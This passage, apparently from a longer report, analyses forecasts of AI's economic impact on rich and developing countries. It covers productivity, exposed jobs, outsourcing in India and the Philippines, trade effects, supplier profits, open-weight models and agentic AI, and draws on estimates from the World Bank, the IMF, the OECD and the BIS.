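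For the last term they count only firms that use AI regularly in their core business. Today that is about 0.2% of firms in Mexico and 7% in Ireland. They assume that use will spread along the S-shaped path of earlier technologies such as the internet. By 2034 they expect 30% to 60% of firms in leading countries such as the United States and Korea to use AI this way, compared with 2% to 10% in Mexico and Colombia.

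The table works through the formula for two imaginary economies, using round numbers close to theirs.

| | Rich economy | Middle-income economy |
|---|---|---|
| Share of output from the most exposed services | 30% | 10% |
| Exposure in those services | 48% | 48% |
| Exposure in the rest of the economy | 25% | 17% |
| Average exposure | 32% | 20% |
| Rise in adoption over ten years | 40 points | 5 points |
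| Gain per task | 30% | 30% |
| Productivity gain over ten years | 3.8% | 0.3% |

The rich economy gains nearly 13 times as much as the middle-income economy. If the middle-income economy matched the rich economy's AI adoption but kept its own mix of jobs, its gain would rise from 0.3% to 2.4%. If it acquired the rich economy's mix of jobs but adopted AI no faster, its gain would be only 0.5%.

Filippucci and colleagues add another 50% for the investment that usually follows higher productivity. That brings the totals to about 5.7% and 0.45%, or roughly $5,100 a year per person at American income levels and $60 at Mexican ones. Their own results, which also account for trade, show a similar gap. AI adds 0.4 to 1.2 percentage points to annual income growth in Luxembourg, Switzerland and the United States, but 0.03 to 0.2 in Mexico and Colombia and 0.05 to 0.25 in Indonesia and South Africa.

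India is an exception, with 0.4 to 1 point, but its result depends on a doubtful assumption about how many firms already use AI. The researchers' statistical model estimates that 0.04% of Indian firms use it regularly today. They mostly report a version that starts from 9.3%, which is 1.5 times the American rate, because several less systematic surveys suggest far higher use than the model does. But according to the World Bank, the Enterprise Survey, which used the same questions in both countries, found that Indian firms use AI less than American ones. India's gain is therefore probably well below the headline figure.

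Acemoglu's own estimate for the United States is only 0.66% over ten years. He expects firms to find it profitable to automate fewer than 5% of American tasks in that time, whereas the rich economy in the table uses AI for about 13%.

### Jobs at risk and jobs AI could improve

According to the World Bank, generative AI puts 4.5% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries at risk of automation, compared with 14.2% in high-income countries. The gap is much smaller for jobs in which AI could meaningfully raise productivity, which make up 16.2% of jobs in low- and middle-income countries and 18.7% in high-income countries. Poorer countries therefore have 3.6 jobs that AI could make more productive for every one it puts at risk, while rich countries have 1.3. These figures are the main basis for the World Bank's claim that AI will mostly help workers in developing countries instead of replacing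 them.

The percentages are shares of jobs, not income. In Kenya, finance, software and professional services provided only 2% of jobs between 2006 and 2019 but 19% of economic growth. Losing a few of these jobs therefore does much more economic harm than their share of employment would imply.

International Monetary Fund (IMF) economists estimate that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in advanced economies, 40% in emerging and developing ones and 26% in low-income countries, according to the World Bank's *How much will AI affect global growth?* (2026). The World Bank's two categories add up to only 33% in high-income countries and 21% elsewhere. Such estimates are usually based on people or AI models judging whether AI could help with each task on a list. They don't account for whether the worker has a computer or for new tasks that AI creates.

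The scores are still useful. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) combined occupation scores with employment data for 141 countries and found that the results predict national figures on AI use from Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI. Part of that match may reflect income, since richer countries have more office work and better access to AI.

### What the forecasts imply for growth

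The World Bank applied Acemoglu's method to 52 countries and estimated that AI will raise productivity more than twice as much in advanced economies as in developing ones. As with the two imaginary economies, adoption accounts for most of the difference.

The World Bank also estimates how AI could affect potential growth, the fastest pace an economy can sustain without rising inflation. Without AI, it expects potential growth of 1.2% a year in advanced economies and 4.1% in developing ones during the 2020s. In its most optimistic case for AI, these rates rise to 3.6% and 4.9%. Developing economies would be richer than without AI, but they would catch up more slowly. If these rates continued, their output would double relative to that of advanced economies in about 25 years without AI and about 56 years in the optimistic case.

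In *Economic impact of AI in emerging market economies*, a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), Gambacorta, Kharroubi and colleagues (2026) compare countries using the IMF's AI Preparedness Index, which scores digital infrastructure, skills, innovation and regulation. The same improvement in a country's score is associated with 0.6 points of extra growth in advanced economies and 0.45 in emerging ones, because emerging economies have less of the office work that AI speeds up.

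If AI raised American productivity by 0.5% a year for a decade, output in advanced economies would rise by over 2 percentage points more than in emerging ones. If countries halved their preparedness gap with the United States, the difference would be less than 1 point. The 0.5% is an assumption, so the exercise shows how countries might share a gain of that size but doesn't predict the gain.

The BIS averages also hide large differences. Its emerging group includes Korea, Singapore, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates, which are high-income countries with strong digital infrastructure. Many middle-income members score poorly on skills and regulation, so the group's average probably makes their position look better than it is.

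The World Bank's most optimistic scenario instead starts from global productivity growth of 0.8% a year and adds a boost from AI each year from 2026 to 2039. The last column below assumes that output rises in line with productivity, as the World Bank's scenarios do.

| Scenario | Productivity growth | Extra output by the end of 2039 |
|---|---|---|
| Midpoint of published estimates | 1.4% a year | 9% |
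| Optimistic estimates | 1.8% a year | 15% |
| Transformative | 2.7% a year | 30% |

In the transformative scenario, productivity growth matches the strongest ten-year rate on record across economies. This would make the 2030s the best decade for global growth since the 1970s. But the scenario gives every group of countries the same boost and leaves out the time firms take to adopt AI, the investment they need and the disruption to jobs. The World Bank itself calls equal gains "especially optimistic" for developing economies.

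The middle scenario rests partly on work by economists at Goldman Sachs, an investment bank. Filippucci and colleagues report that their estimated gains are smaller than early estimates from Goldman Sachs and McKinsey, a consultancy. Both companies profit when clients invest in AI, which is a reason for caution. But an early estimate from Brookings was also higher than that of Filippucci and colleagues, so commercial interest can't fully explain the higher estimates.

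### Cheaper imports and cheaper exports

A country can gain from AI that other countries use. If AI makes American software or German engineering cheaper, Mexican firms that buy them benefit. Filippucci and colleagues estimate that gains from abroad could account for up to half of the total benefit in the Latin American and central and eastern European members of the OECD.

But the same process lowers the prices of what a country sells. To test this, the researchers let every country except one adopt AI, leaving out each country in turn. The country without AI paid less for imports but lost export income to cheaper competitors, so its gains were modest. The loss was greatest for countries that export the services AI improves most.

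The Philippine outsourcing industry, which handles calls and paperwork for foreign companies, employs about 1.3 million people. If an AI assistant helps its support agents solve 15% more problems an hour, as in a trial there, and clients keep paying the same price per problem, Philippine firms earn 15% more per agent. But competitors in India with the same tool can push the price down by 13%, which returns revenue per agent to its original level. The American clients then get the whole gain. Open-weight models make that outcome more likely, because a competitor can download the same tool.

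Lower prices could bring in more work. They could also come too late, if clients decide to let AI answer the calls at home.

### Evidence on outsourced work

Gambacorta and colleagues cite early evidence of harm to call centres and other outsourced office work in India and the Philippines. The World Bank reports that monthly job listings in South Asia fell by about 20% in the white-collar occupations that AI can most easily replace. Hiring slowed more at firms with foreign owners or customers than at local ones. Multinationals can move work between countries easily, so some may have taken tasks back or automated them.

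Studies have reached different conclusions about how AI affects outsourcing. Among those the World Bank cites, Betai and Chen (2026) found that generative AI displaced services outsourced through online platforms. Bastos and Nayyar (2026) found no measurable effect in American data on services trade. Stapleton and O'Kane (2021) found that AI increased the offshoring of services, because it made firms more productive and able to buy more. Their study predates ChatGPT, so it is weak evidence about tools that can write an email or answer a customer.

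The other two studies may both be right. A company can stop hiring an online freelancer within a week, while a bank with a call-centre contract in Manila may be tied to it for years. If that explains their different findings, the platforms are an early warning for the rest of the industry. Or the platforms may have had more of the short writing and translation jobs that chatbots do well.

In data from 84 economies, advertisements for jobs that AI can replace fell sharply in high-income countries after ChatGPT's release, but the effect elsewhere was too small to distinguish from zero. The data cover poorer countries unevenly, and a small average fall could hide a large one in a few cities that depend on outsourcing.

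Countries that hoped to follow India and the Philippines are vulnerable too. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have set themselves up as regional exporters of services, and the World Bank notes that unemployment in parts of their region is concentrated among educated young people. The World Bank's *Harnessing AI for Development* (2025) warns of "premature de-professionalization", in which skilled service jobs stop growing as a share of employment while a country is still fairly poor. This may do more damage than losing existing jobs, but it is harder to measure because jobs that were never created don't appear in employment data.

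Remittances, the money that migrants send home, also link countries' incomes. Murugan and colleagues estimate that remittances from workers in Russia equal 37% of Tajikistan's output. AI could directly affect few jobs in Tajikistan but many in Russia, and job losses among Tajik migrants there would reduce their families' incomes at home.

Some exports are growing because of AI. Goods used to build and run AI, such as chips, servers and other electronics, grew from about 13% of world trade in 2023 to nearly 17% by the end of 2025. Low- and middle-income countries supply about a third of these exports by value, led by China, Mexico, Malaysia, Viet Nam and Thailand. The gains go to countries that already had electronics factories, so they offer little to a Kenyan or Jordanian graduate who would have worked in a call centre.

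### Users' gains and suppliers' profits

When AI saves a firm time, the firm gains. The fee it pays covers the supplier's costs and profit, and most of that money goes abroad. Filippucci and colleagues leave out the costs and profits of AI producers. They assume that competition among AI companies will pass productivity gains on to users through low prices. If it doesn't, their estimates are too high for countries that buy AI from abroad.

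As with the 50-step software repair, fees take a larger share of the gain where wages are low. If AI saves 30% of an hour's work in both the United States and Kenya and costs the same in both, the fee takes a larger share of the gain in Kenya because the time saved is worth less there.

| | American firm | Kenyan firm |
|---|---|---|
| Hourly pay | $50 | $3 |
| Value of the time saved | $15.00 | $0.90 |
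| Share the firm keeps if AI costs $0.30 | 98% | 67% |
| Share the firm keeps if AI costs $0.10 | 99% | 89% |

The lower price would make little difference to the American firm, but it raises the Kenyan firm's net gain by a third. Cheaper open-weight models therefore matter more to users in poorer countries, provided the cheaper model does the job equally well.

Open weights lower prices mainly at the expense of the companies that make models. If the licence allows it, rival hosts can undercut a developer such as Moonshot because its prices are well above the cost of computing. Customers still have to pay for the computing, and that money goes to the owners of chips and data centres. Even before open models became so strong, the World Bank noted that chip suppliers such as NVIDIA and cloud companies could squeeze model makers from both sides. Free weights weaken model makers further but may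 increase demand for chips and cloud services.

The ownership of these suppliers also affects workers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI could shift income from workers to shareholders. In European regions, each doubling of AI innovation has been associated with a fall of 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points in workers' share of income, from an average of 52%. A European government can tax some of the shareholders who gain, but a government in Nairobi or Bogotá has much less to tax if foreigners own all the chips, clouds and models.

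### Local firms and openness

A middle-income country has a better chance of earning money by adapting models than by making them. The World Bank classified about 3,600 AI start-ups in developing countries and found that 72% adapt existing technology for other businesses and 12% adapt it for consumers, while under 1% try to advance the technology itself. A company in Monterrey that charged a workshop $50 a month and paid a foreign supplier $10 for the model would have $40 left for wages and profit. If a hosted open model cost $3 instead, the company would have $47 left, or could cut its price.

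Open weights don't supply the capital to start such a company. By July 2025, AI start-ups in low- and middle-income countries other than China had received less than 2% of the world's venture funding for AI, while American start-ups had received 73%. Part of the gap exists because American start-ups train very expensive models, which a firm adapting an existing model doesn't need to do.

According to Digital Watch's *OECD links AI openness to innovation and economic growth*, the OECD also argues in a discussion paper for the G7 that openness moves business towards firms that adapt models. The paper estimates that open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance at launch, often at a much lower price. It also finds that economic growth is correlated with open-source AI activity, measured by GitHub contributions, across 33 countries.

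The price comparison is more useful than the growth result. A growing economy employs more programmers, who contribute more code, so growth could be causing openness rather than resulting from it. GitHub contributions also measure how much people build with open software, not how many firms use it. The OECD wrote the paper to describe benefits and left risks for later work.

Lower prices also don't automatically raise adoption, the factor that matters most in the formula. Filippucci and colleagues predict adoption from digital infrastructure, skills and capacity for innovation, none of which change when a developer publishes weights. Even if open weights doubled the rise in adoption in the imaginary middle-income economy from 5 points to 10, its gain would reach 0.6%, which is worthwhile but still less than a sixth of the rich economy's.

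### Forecasts based on older models

All these forecasts are based on older AI. Filippucci and colleagues judge which tasks AI can help with by what language models could do in 2023. Gambacorta and colleagues use a measure from 2021, before ChatGPT. The 30% gain per task comes from experiments in which people did the work with a model's help. Agents that finish long tasks could change every term in the formula.

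Agents raise exposure because they can do whole jobs that earlier models could do only in parts. Filippucci and colleagues partly allow for this with a second measure, which adds software built around the models and raises exposure to between 30% and 60% of tasks. Agents could also raise the gain per task well above 30%, since a person who only has to check the result may save most of the time the task used to take. If the gain per task doubled to 60%, and exposure rose to 50% in the imaginary rich economy and 30% in the middle-income one, their gains would be 12% and 0.9%. Both gains would be about three times as large as before, and the gap between them would grow from 3.5 percentage points to 11.

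Agents that take over specialists' setup work could also raise adoption. Middle-income countries would benefit most, since low adoption is their biggest handicap. Firms would still need usable records and people able to check the results.

AI agents may also put at risk some of the 16.2% of jobs that the World Bank expects AI to improve, adding to the 4.5% already at risk. Many jobs count as improvable because AI can do some of their tasks and a person must do the rest. When an agent can do the rest, the employer may no longer need the person. Jobs done entirely on a computer for clients abroad could be affected first.

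The World Bank does model faster technical progress. In its moderate scenario, AI could affect 25% of employment in low- and middle-income countries by 2035. In its advanced scenario, AI can also do manual work and the share passes 50%. The World Bank concludes that adoption matters more than technical progress, because rapid progress raises exposure about fourfold while rapid adoption raises use nearly twentyfold. Neither set of scenarios changes the gain per task, the term that agents may alter most.
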